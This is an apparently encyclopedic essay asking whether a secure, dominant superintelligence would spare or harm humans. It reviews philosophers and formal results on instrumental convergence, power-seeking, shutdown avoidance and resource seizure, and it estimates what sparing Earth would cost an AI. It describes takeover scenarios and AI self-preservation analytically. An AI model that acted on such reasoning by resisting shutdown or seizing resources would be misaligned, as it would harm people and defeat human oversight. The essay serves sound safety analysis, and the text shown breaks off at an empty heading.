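# Would a secure and dominant AI become benign toward weaker humans?

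## The claim and the reasons the strong have for harming the weak

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Much of the argument over whether anyone should build one depends on what it would do to people who could no longer control it. Some writers argue that an agent that is powerful and secure from threats has no need to hurt anybody. They conclude that a superintelligence would be dangerous, if at all, only during its rise, while humans could still switch it off or build a rival. After that, they expect it would ignore people, or perhaps look after them.

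Nietzsche (1887) made a similar claim about human communities in *“Guilt,” “Bad Conscience,” and the Like*, the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals*. He compared a community to a creditor whose members owe it obedience in return for protection. In his account, a weak community treats a lawbreaker like a conquered enemy, because the breach endangers it. As the community grows more powerful, it stops outlawing him and even shields him from the anger of the people he wronged. If something weakens or endangers the community, the harsh penalties return. Private creditors also become more humane as they get richer, until a creditor's wealth is measured by how much injury he can bear without really suffering. Nietzsche imagined a society so sure of its power that it could ask "What do my parasites matter to me?" and let its wrongdoers go free, a mercy he considered the privilege of the strongest.

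Nietzsche gave no historical cases for this, and the passage concerns only how harshly a community answers an injury. The strong lose one reason for hurting the weak, but the rest of the essay gives them several others, which can apply even to people who have done them no injury. A creditor who cannot recover his money accepts instead the pleasure of venting his power on someone powerless. Noble households kept someone for the company to torment. Nietzsche also says that life itself works by injuring and exploiting, and that sacrificing the mass of humanity to one stronger species of man "would be a progress".

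### The claim applied to AI

In the short essay *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues that humans can be calm about AIs because they would have abundant places to live. Humans can live only in a thin shell of air around one small planet, but AIs could live anywhere, so they would leave the Earth and not return. Tipler compares this to the East African Rift Valley, which almost everyone's ancestors left and nobody now wants to return to. But he also allows that AIs might take other planets apart. An AI that could use the matter in Mars could presumably use the matter in the Earth too, and Tipler offers little beyond the Rift Valley comparison to explain why it would leave the nearest supply alone.

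Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on neural networks, argues that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another. In a BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that most beings, from politicians to frogs, care chiefly about others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. He thought AIs would no more set out to kill humans than humans set out to kill ants, whose combined weight he put at about that of all humanity. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he added that AIs would emigrate to space because it holds a billion times more sunlight than the Earth receives. He argued that people have most to fear from other people, who share their goals and must fight them for the same things.

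In the same newspaper interview Schmidhuber conceded that humans have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. Accidental harm of this kind is the main danger to an ant. An earlier exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, fits the optimism even less well. In it he expected users to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and the availability of physical resources to determine which goals helped AIs multiply and become dominant. The winners would be good at acquiring resources, and it is hard to see why they would leave the Earth's alone.

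Defenders of the claim also appeal to ecology, where stronger species seldom exterminate weaker ones. Humans keep bees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because swimming elsewhere is less trouble than fighting them, and ignore plankton. Greater power makes it easier to destroy a nuisance, but also easier to avoid it or bargain with it, so power alone is no reason to expect extermination.

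The reasons for these peaceful relations may not protect humans from a dominant AI. Bees are safe only while nothing cheaper does their job. Avoiding conflict is worthwhile largely because opponents can hit back, and nobody could hit back at an AI that had outgrown all opposition. Indifference would remain, but people have destroyed a good deal of rainforest, and whatever lived in it, through indifference. The count of peaceful relations is also biased towards survivors, because it leaves out species that people have wiped out.

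The most recent statement is a July conference paper by Van Belle (2026), *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In an appendix on the worst things such a being might do, Van Belle sees no obvious reason for any "sane" sentient being to kill others unless they present a real threat. Van Belle argues that the computing equipment and energy an ASI would want are easier to get elsewhere, probably in space, that slavery makes no sense when robots work better and cost less, and that revenge achieves nothing. Van Belle adds that keeping humans happy would require almost nothing of a sufficiently advanced AI, and that if even selfish humanity can set aside land for conservation, an AI could surely do as much.

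Van Belle is more guarded in the body of the paper than in the appendix. The body proposes eight principles that superior minds might hold, acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports them, and gives each a confidence level. Van Belle has low confidence that morality rises with sentience, but high confidence that an AI would put its own needs above human ones and that superior minds would vary more than humans do in how good or evil they are. Van Belle also allows for purely egoistic AIs that seek power and resources. For the appendix's argument to work, "sane" must exclude all of these possibilities, and it is not clear what justifies that.

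The best version of the claim is roughly that harming people takes effort, so an agent needs a reason to do it. The usual reasons are that the victims are dangerous or that they hold something scarce. On this view, humans could not endanger a superintelligence that had outgrown every threat, and it could find energy and matter elsewhere with little extra effort. It would give up little by sparing humans, so it would have no reason to harm them and, if it cared about them even slightly, some reason to help.

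### Secure, dominant and benign

The argument conflates dominance with security. An agent is *dominant* if it is strong enough that no other party can stop or punish it, and *secure* if it faces no serious threat to its survival, power or goals. An AI that could defeat every army on Earth tomorrow but expected a laboratory to build its equal within five years would be dominant but insecure. It would have an excellent reason to close that laboratory, or to disable everyone capable of running one.

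The claim covers only how an AI would treat humans once it no longer faced threats, so it doesn't rule out harm before then. It therefore leaves aside much of what people fear from an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. (An AI is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want.) If a takeover involved killing, most of it might happen before the AI was secure, as a way of becoming secure.

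One of Van Belle's own reasons for hope applies only if the AI is insecure. A superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that a stronger successor would treat it the same way. That hope could motivate an AI that expected to be overtaken, but not one that was certain of staying dominant.

*Benign* means not harming the weaker party, and it has three grades: not killing, leaving alone, and actively helping. Tipler and Schmidhuber both predict that AIs would leave humans alone. Van Belle goes further and imagines the AI setting up a playpark, a zoo or a Garden of Eden for people to live in. But in one of the scenarios Van Belle borrows from the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI acts as a zookeeper and keeps some humans alive and more or less cared for, and Van Belle marks that outcome "very bad" for humanity. Humans do not meet even the lowest grade toward individual ant nests. They pose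 no danger to ants as a group, but builders bury particular colonies every day without noticing.

### Fear, gain, glory and side effects

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave the classic list of reasons one party attacks another: competition, diffidence (his word for distrust) and glory. Men driven by competition use violence to seize other people, their families and their cattle. Men driven by distrust use it to protect their own, and men driven by glory use it over trifles, such as a word or a smile that slights them. From here on, the *gain motive* means harming others to get something they have, which corresponds to Hobbes's competition, and the *fear motive* means harming others because they are or might become a threat, which corresponds to his distrust.

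Security ends the fear motive by definition. The gain motive remains, because a seized field grows the same crop whether or not its owner could ever have been dangerous. Security also removes the defensive part of the glory motive. Hobbes's men answer contempt with damage partly to set an example for onlookers, and a party that nobody can challenge doesn't need to set one. But enjoying dominance requires no threat, as Nietzsche's creditor shows. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that the appetite for dominance comes from evolution and that machines need not share it.

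Hobbes was listing causes of quarrel, so he left out harm that involves no quarrel. *By-product harm* is harm that the stronger party neither seeks nor cares enough to avoid. If the waste heat from an AI's factories made a region too hot for crops, the AI would gain nothing from the hunger that followed. It would prevent the hunger only if it cared enough about the people there to spend the resources needed to cool or move the factories. If it did not care about them at all, it would not spend even a small amount.

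Fear also restrains the strong. Hobbes wrote that where an invader has only one man's strength to fear, anyone who plants, builds or owns a good piece of land can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life. The attackers come because they have no reason to fear him. Making the strong safe therefore removes fear both as a reason to attack and as a reason to hold back.

A small sum helps to keep track of this. Let *G* be what the stronger party gets by harming the weaker, and *F* the value to it of removing a possible threat. Let *R* be the loss it expects from resistance or punishment, and *C* every other cost of the harm, including effort, lost labour or trade, and whatever distress it feels on the victims' behalf. It attacks when

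*G* + *F* > *C* + *R*

Security sets *F* to zero and dominance sets *R* to zero, so the strong party attacks only if *G* > *C*. Whether this change helps the weak depends on the values. The claim's defenders have in mind a case like *G* = 1, *F* = 4, *C* = 2 and *R* = 2, where the strong party attacks while it is frightened (5 against 4) and stops once it is secure and dominant (1 against 2). The case of Hobbes's farmer is more like *G* = 3, *F* = 1, *C* = 2 and *R* = 4, where the strong party holds back at first (4 against 6) and attacks once nobody can punish it (3 against 2).

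Security alone therefore removes an AI's need to harm us (*F* = 0), but it doesn't show that the AI has nothing to gain by harming us. That second claim means that *G* is no larger than *C*, and it needs a separate argument. Tipler, Schmidhuber and Van Belle offer one, pointing to the sunlight and matter in space. But plentiful resources elsewhere only make it easier to do without the Earth, which would still be worth something to an agent that could use both.

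How much an agent can use depends on its *final goal*, the thing it wants for its own sake. An AI that would be content with one modest thing might need only a single data centre, but an AI that wanted as much as possible of something would always have a use for more. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) recounts two ways in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom said a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. It might come to see people as a threat or a nuisance, or it might pursue a goal that people had given it in a way they failed to foresee. In his thought experiment about the second case, a machine built to make paperclips uses humans as raw material. Perfect security would calm an AI that saw people as a threat, but it would not stop a paperclip maker from using their bodies.

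Paperclips are a deliberately silly goal, and Van Belle calls the scenario unrealistic. But the worry applies to other goals too if agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*. If it holds for secure agents as well as threatened ones, *G* is above zero for most AIs, whatever their final goals. Several formal theorems on resource-seeking bear on how far the thesis holds.

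### What the weak could count on

If *G* is larger than the effort of taking, the weak have no protection except whatever concern the strong have for them. David Hume examined almost exactly this situation in 1751. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) quotes his passage in full and then tests it.

Hume saw the rules of justice as a device for keeping possessions stable, useful only where goods are moderately scarce, people are moderately selfish and the parties are roughly equal in power. He then imagined a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, even under the worst provocation. The "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply. The creatures could have no rights or property, and would keep their belongings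 only by permission. "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign", Hume wrote, and only compassion and kindness would restrain the strong.

In Hume's story, humans are as secure and dominant as anyone could be, and they still covet things. He never suggested that security would stop this. He also did not think the weak would be miserable, because he took goodwill to be a nearly universal part of human nature. In his account, the strong have both wants and a conscience, and how the weak live depends on how far conscience restrains those wants.

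Zagorac sees little room for kindness to protect the weak. People can feel for anyone, but they mostly act for those close to them. Even then, kindness is largely optional, since it makes a person more admirable but lacking it is not a crime. It operates when the strong have no interests of their own at stake, whereas the weak most need protection when their interests conflict with those of the strong. The strong also decide what counts as kindness. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, space travellers find a people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The people understand the danger and refuse to leave, but the travellers, meaning well, carry them off against their will.

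Zagorac also cites a remark by the political philosopher Brian Barry that humans would be the weak species if they met one with sufficiently advanced technology. Hume's modest comfort for the weak was that the strong would treat them gently out of sympathy, a capacity for catching the feelings of others that he thought nearly all humans were born with. An AI in the stronger position would not gain that capacity from being secure and dominant. It would have sympathy, or some substitute, only if its makers had managed to build it in or it had arisen in training by luck.

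### Whether a kind master would be enough

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects to a dominant AI even if it does become benign. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Sparrow holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. On this view, a kind owner still dominates a pet, even if the owner never uses that power.

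Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would leave people unfree even if it consulted them and did as they asked. Governments do something similar, but citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Nor would it be enough for the AI never to want to act against people, since it still could if it did want to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent at all. He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

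Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by applying the same argument to a perfectly good God. Such a God could also interfere at will. Nobody could remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's everyday test for freedom from domination. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to resist that conclusion, and suggests that they reject the premise that people should want to be free without qualification.

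In Luck's example, humanity grows decadent on the gifts of a friendly AI and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. The slaughter goes ahead in the version where the AI cannot act against human wishes, but the AI intervenes in the version where it can. The second future seems clearly better, although the AI in it dominates people. Parents likewise have power over their children that the children cannot check, and few would want to abolish it. Luck argues that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with the existence of someone who would interfere only when it was right to.

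Luck and Sparrow agree on more than their exchange suggests. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. His defence works only if the dominator has the right motives, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would have them. The loss of freedom that Sparrow objects to follows from the scenario itself. An AI that no one can stop or punish has the capacity to interfere that Pettit describes, however it behaves, so no evidence about how strong parties behave could answer Sparrow's objection. Such evidence can help show whether the AI would kill people, leave them alone or help them.

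### What the evidence should show

Nobody has yet observed a secure and dominant AI, so the evidence has to come from theory, powerful humans and weaker machines. Both those who accept the claim and those who doubt it expect the strong to do less harm out of fear as threats fade, so a finding that governments kill less when they feel safe would do little to decide between them. To test the claim, we need cases where the weak pose no threat but own something worth taking or are in the way.

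| Kind of evidence | If security makes the dominant benign | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Formal arguments about resource-seeking | For most final goals, an agent stops acquiring resources once nothing threatens it | More resources go on serving most final goals, and the agent keeps taking them |
| Estimates of what sparing humanity would cost | The cost is so low that slight concern, or some practical use for humans, would cover it | The cost is more than the AI would pay, which for an AI with no concern and no use for humans means any cost at all |
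| Economic models of unchecked rulers | Rulers take less from their subjects as their hold on power becomes safer | Rulers take whatever pays, and hold back only where ruining their subjects would cost them income |
| Statistics on state violence | Killing, repression and land seizure all follow threats and nearly vanish without them | Killing may follow threats, but states also seize land and labour from people who threaten nobody |
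| The history of subordinated peoples | Conquerors stop taking land and labour soon after resistance ends | The taking continues after resistance ends, or speeds up |
| The treatment of animals | People harm mainly dangerous animals and leave the rest in peace | People do most harm to animals that are useful or in the way |
| Experiments on people given power | People whose power is safe treat others better than people whose power is at risk, and no worse than people without power | People with safe power still take more than people without it |
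| The behaviour of current AI systems | Models do harm mainly when they face shutdown, replacement or a threat to their goals | Models also do harm in the course of ordinary tasks, with nothing threatening them |

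## Formal arguments on whether a secure agent would still take resources

A secure AI has a reason to harm people only if it can still gain something by it. Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any powerful AI could still gain something, even a robot whose only goal was to play chess. The robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot plays no chess. It would also gather space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these help with almost any goal, and by default it would do so regardless of whom it hurt. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so careful designers might manage to change this default.

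Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five means that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would therefore often have reason to eliminate threats and to acquire physical resources without limit. Bostrom was more certain that humans are resources than that they are threats. He wrote in a footnote that they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

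Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence with no rivals could have reasons to take vast resources. He called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that it would want only enough to run its own mind, plus perhaps some virtual reality. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, such as faster computers, living things or simulated civilisations, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Expansion would also become steadily easier. A single self-copying probe could start the settlement of much of the universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even if each extra star was worth very little. Impatience would not prevent it, because an AI that cared little about gains in the distant future would care equally little about downsides in the distant future.

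All this is informal, and "a wide range of final goals" is vague. Several authors have since tried to prove something more exact.

### A model with nothing to fear in it

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closest to a formal test of the secure case. Its model universe consists of *n* separate regions. At each step, the agent picks an action for every region at once, and the action for region *i* and the region's current state *s*ᵢ together determine its next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources, while others produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, and technologies that make new kinds of action possible.

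The agent scores the final state of each region separately and adds up the scores:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent then carries out the feasible plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state the region ends in. If people live in a region *h* to which the agent is indifferent, it has no preference about what happens to them there, and *h* matters to it only as a source of resources to use elsewhere.

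A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that gives back at least what it uses and at some point yields something new. Solar panels are the standard example, since they take energy to make but later repay it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about cheap lunches in a region like *h*:

- If the agent can fit a cheap lunch in *h* around one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from *h*.
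- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes some.
- This remains true of an agent that cares somewhat about *h*, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the state of *h* could make to its score.

The agent in this universe has no rival, and nobody can switch it off, punish it or change its goals. In the earlier inequality, where a strong party attacks when *G* + *F* > *C* + *R*, both *F* and *R* are therefore zero, yet the agent still takes from people. It would trade with them only while trading yielded more than taking.

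The theorems show only that the agent takes something from the human region. An agent that put a few solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on a toy case called the Bit Universe for the stronger claim that the agent would strip the region. Each region there is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X marks a spent cell. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every best plan burns all of the human cells or all but one.

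An agent that does care about the human region also changes it, turning some cells into 1s and burning others until at most one 0 remains, regardless of the pattern the inhabitants would have preferred.

### Two regions, with numbers

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows which assumptions matter. The example has two regions, Space and Earth. The agent wants as much computation as possible in Space and is indifferent to what happens on Earth. Each unit of energy yields one unit of computation. Space supplies 1,000 units of energy. Earth would supply another 10, but extracting them would use up 2.

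If the agent leaves the Earth alone, it ends up with 1,000 units. Stripping the Earth uses up 2 units and yields 10, which leaves it with 1,008. It therefore strips the Earth, even though more than 99 percent of its resources come from Space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply this way to Tipler's argument that AIs would have plenty of room elsewhere. They doubt that taking the Earth would use up more resources than it yields, because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. An AI would presumably also start out on Earth, so the Earth's resources would be the first within its reach.

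If extraction uses up 12 units instead of 2, stripping the Earth leaves the agent with 998, so it stays away. This would protect people only while extraction used up more than it yielded, and Bostrom expects better technology to make resources easier to acquire.

The agent might also value the Earth. With the extraction cost back at 2, if it gives the Earth as it stands 5 points more than a stripped Earth, it compares 1,005 with 1,008 and still strips it. At 20 points, it compares 1,020 with 1,008 and leaves it alone. The threshold is 8 points, the net energy it would gain by stripping the Earth. But an agent that passes this threshold could still harm people. If it gives 50 points to an Earth covered in unbroken forest and could bring this about for 3 units of energy, it would clear away the farms and cities, since 1,000 − 3 + 50 = 1,047. To be safe, people need the AI to value something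 close to what they value themselves, not just the place where they live.

Finally, suppose the indifferent agent wants 900 units of computation and has no use for more. It can reach 900 without touching the Earth, so it doesn't need the extra energy. But it has no reason to leave the Earth alone either. Stripping the Earth is one of several equally good plans, and what happens to people would depend on which one the agent picks.

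### Keeping options open

Another group of theorems is about an agent's options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined a state's power as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, one that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine gets 9/10.

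An agent can't leave shutdown once it is in it, so shutdown scores badly on this measure. If an agent could end up in any of ten states, including shutdown, and its goal was to be in just one of them, only one of the ten possible goals would favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues generalised this by swapping rewards. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and some other lasting state produces a function that favours staying on. They concluded that an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run would avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Similarly, a Pac-Man player would avoid the ghosts under most scoring rules.

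These proofs are weak evidence against the claim that a secure AI would be benign. Avoiding shutdown is self-protection, which a dominant AI would not need because nobody could shut it down. Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture about taking resources at other agents' expense. It covers very patient agents, whose discount factor (how much they value the next period relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1) is close to 1. They added that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking would lead an agent to disempower others.

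### If an AI's desires were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis by assuming that we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants. He imagined an AI called Sia and gave each complete way the world could turn out a random value for her, independent of the others. Sia does whatever best satisfies these desires. Gallow proved that, for any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, so if she had to choose between stripping the Earth and leaving it alone, the odds would be even.

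He did find three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires (at least in many simple decisions), and towards acts that allow her more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose ten prizes come up one after another and taking one ends the game. The prize on offer will be her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits. This bias can work against survival. If a safe option ends the game but a round of Russian roulette leads to further rounds, Sia tends to pick the roulette because it allows more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources.

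The apparent conflict with Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes mostly from different assumptions about indifference. Their agent cares about nothing on Earth and is indifferent to the act of taking, whereas Sia has a separate preference about every detail of every possible future. If the agent in the two-region example also had a random liking or dislike for stripping the Earth, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8 units, it would strip the Earth about 84 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1,000 units, the 8 units of energy would hardly matter, and the figure would fall to 50.3 percent. A goal like making as many paperclips as possible is close to total indifference, while Sia is at the opposite extreme. Real AIs presumably fall somewhere between, and Gallow thinks only empirical work can show what they will want.

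Even odds would protect people poorly, and with a dominant Sia the odds could be much worse. Suppose she could bring about any of a thousand futures, and people are alive in only ten of them. If she is equally likely to prefer each one, people have a one in a hundred chance of surviving. Their deaths would be a by-product of her bringing about the future she liked best, so they could happen even if she didn't fear people or want anything they own.

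Gallow's results give the claim some support. Sia's bias towards keeping her desires gives her a reason to act against people who might try to change them, and that reason disappears once nobody can. If the strongest of Bostrom's convergent means is a form of self-protection, security would remove more of the danger than Bostrom supposed. But Gallow's argument gives no reason to think that being secure would make Sia want a world with people in it.

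### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option expands this range in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that gaining money, energy or computing power roughly fits this description because these resources help with most aims, though he admits that treating them as useful for every aim is an idealisation.

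Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so the most attractive kind of power depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to probability 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should choose the veto, which guarantees a good outcome, while the boost would produce one only 5/6 of the time. An agent that is happy with just one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to want without knowing something about its goals.

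This difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability can achieve any goal at least as well as it could without it, and most goals better. Tarsney therefore expects most agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power to be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence when an agent has many rivals of similar strength.

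Tarsney's doubts are therefore weakest for an AI that could become dominant. An AI with absolute power would have no more power to seek, but being stronger than humanity falls far short of absolute power. An AI that nobody on Earth could stop might still lack the matter and energy for most of what it wanted to build.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. People would be in that position with an AI only if it deferred to them, or if they and the AI wanted the same things.

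### Useful resources and catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily do what would be useful to it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To show that AI threatens humanity, one must show that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently. Thorstad calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* and argues that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

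He concentrates on the formal results of Turner and colleagues. He objects that they prove something about avoiding shutdown, when the argument needs a result about seeking power over people. He also distrusts their way of counting goals. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can never leave. By the same counting, most goals would favour going to Dreamland, so telling an AI about Dreamland would be enough to make it safe. One could reply that the states in Dreamland are so similar that a sensible agent would value them alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. The objection also applies to the thousand futures imagined for Sia, since dividing the ten with people in them more finely could turn them into ten thousand.

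Finally, Thorstad objects that goals do not come from random reshuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Likewise, he argues, a superintelligence developed in a reasonable way need not be lucky to have decent values.

Most of this criticism doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, because they don't depend on counting goals. They assume an agent that is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to the region where people live. To answer them, Thorstad has to argue that nobody is likely to build such an agent, and he argues something close to this. He accepts that training could leave an AI with slightly wrong goals, but thinks it would take far more to produce one that barely minded disempowering humanity. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o,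 an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it had the power to do such a thing.

Even if Thorstad is right, his argument rests on the AI's values, not its security. The person in his example would get away with robbing a bank, so he is in much the same position as an AI that nobody can punish, and only his values hold him back. An AI with similar values would be benign towards people whether or not it had anything to fear from them.

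### Whether security can ever be complete

A real AI could never be as secure as the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because people who had built one superintelligence could try to build another, perhaps with different goals. If the first AI left humanity alone, people would still have engineers, computer chips and considerable knowledge of how to build a rival.

Bostrom notes that a dominant AI might also be unsure whether other superintelligences exist, or might suspect that it is living in a computer simulation run by one of them. He doesn't claim to know how it would respond to these doubts, which could make it more cautious as easily as more aggressive. It might even have to worry about its own copies. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, explains that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing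 one matters less. But each system will be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of any other system's, so an AI with copies around distant stars might reasonably doubt that they all still shared its goals.

Defences and spare copies take matter and energy. An AI that feared a rival from another star might dismantle a harmless country for building material. The harm would come from the gain motive, since the AI would be taking what its victims owned, but it would want the material out of fear. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an AI cares about nothing beyond its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos and build ever stronger defences around that planet. This could go on indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before, because each would also be easier to make.

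### Goals that can be met

The most promising case for a benign AI is one with a *satiable* goal, which it can meet in full. In the two-region example, the agent that wanted only 900 units of computation did not need the Earth. Goals with a short deadline may be safer still. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so it has no reason to delay by gathering resources first.

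This can fail if the AI is uncertain whether it has met its goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and makes them. It can't be completely sure that it has counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the AI has no better use for its resources, it keeps checking and acquires more resources for further checks.

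Suppose this AI has a one-in-a-million chance of failing with the 1,000 units of energy from Space, and that the chance shrinks in proportion as it gets more energy. The 8 net units from the Earth would lower the chance of failure by about 8 in a billion. For an AI that cares about nothing else, this is enough to break the tie against people.

But a gain this small is easy to outweigh. The AI would leave the Earth alone if stripping it carried more than 8 chances in a billion of ruining the whole project, or if the AI cared about people even a hundred-millionth as much as about its paperclips. The agent that wants as much computation as possible would leave the Earth alone only if it valued the Earth at nearly 1 percent of everything it could otherwise have. A satiable goal can therefore make the gain motive extremely weak, though it doesn't remove it.

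One could also design an AI to *satisfice*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Such an AI could eventually stop checking its paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because one reliable way to get a good enough result is to build a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal, and that agent might not stop once the result is good enough.

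For the AI with 32 paperclips, threats from people would matter far more than their resources. If there was a one-in-a-million chance that people would build a rival that destroyed the paperclips, that danger would matter more than a hundred times as much to the AI as the energy it could get from the Earth. It would want to reduce the danger unless doing so was riskier. Killing everyone might well be riskier, since an attack could go wrong. Watching every laboratory, or confiscating the world's advanced computer chips, might be safer than killing people or leaving them alone.

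## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity, and whether it would pay

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent indifferent to what happens to people will take their resources whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. An agent that cared about people slightly might still spare them if it had to give up little enough. We can estimate from physics roughly how much it would have to give up. Nobody knows how to measure how much an AI would be willing to give up, and most of the disagreement is about that.

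### The price in energy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that preserving humans would take a negligible share of a powerful AI's resources, but they don't expect an AI to do it. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares use these figures in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

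The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy human bodies burn. If crops grown under lamps turned 1 percent of the light into food, feeding everyone would take 80,000 gigawatts. People now use another 20,000 or so for heating, transport, industry and everything else. The total is still about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

Leaving the whole planet its sunlight would take more resources. An advanced civilisation might surround its star with a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of orbiting solar collectors, which by default would leave the Earth in the dark. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would orbit faster, so a gap in the swarm would not stay lined up with the Earth on its own. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

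The AI would therefore have to give up at least one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Suppose the swarm circled at Mercury's distance and had a hole in it wide enough for the whole face of the Sun to be visible from the Earth. The hole would let out about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, and nearly all of that would miss the Earth. To bring the loss back down, the AI would have to catch the stray light farther out or use mirrors to send the Earth its share.

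### The price in time

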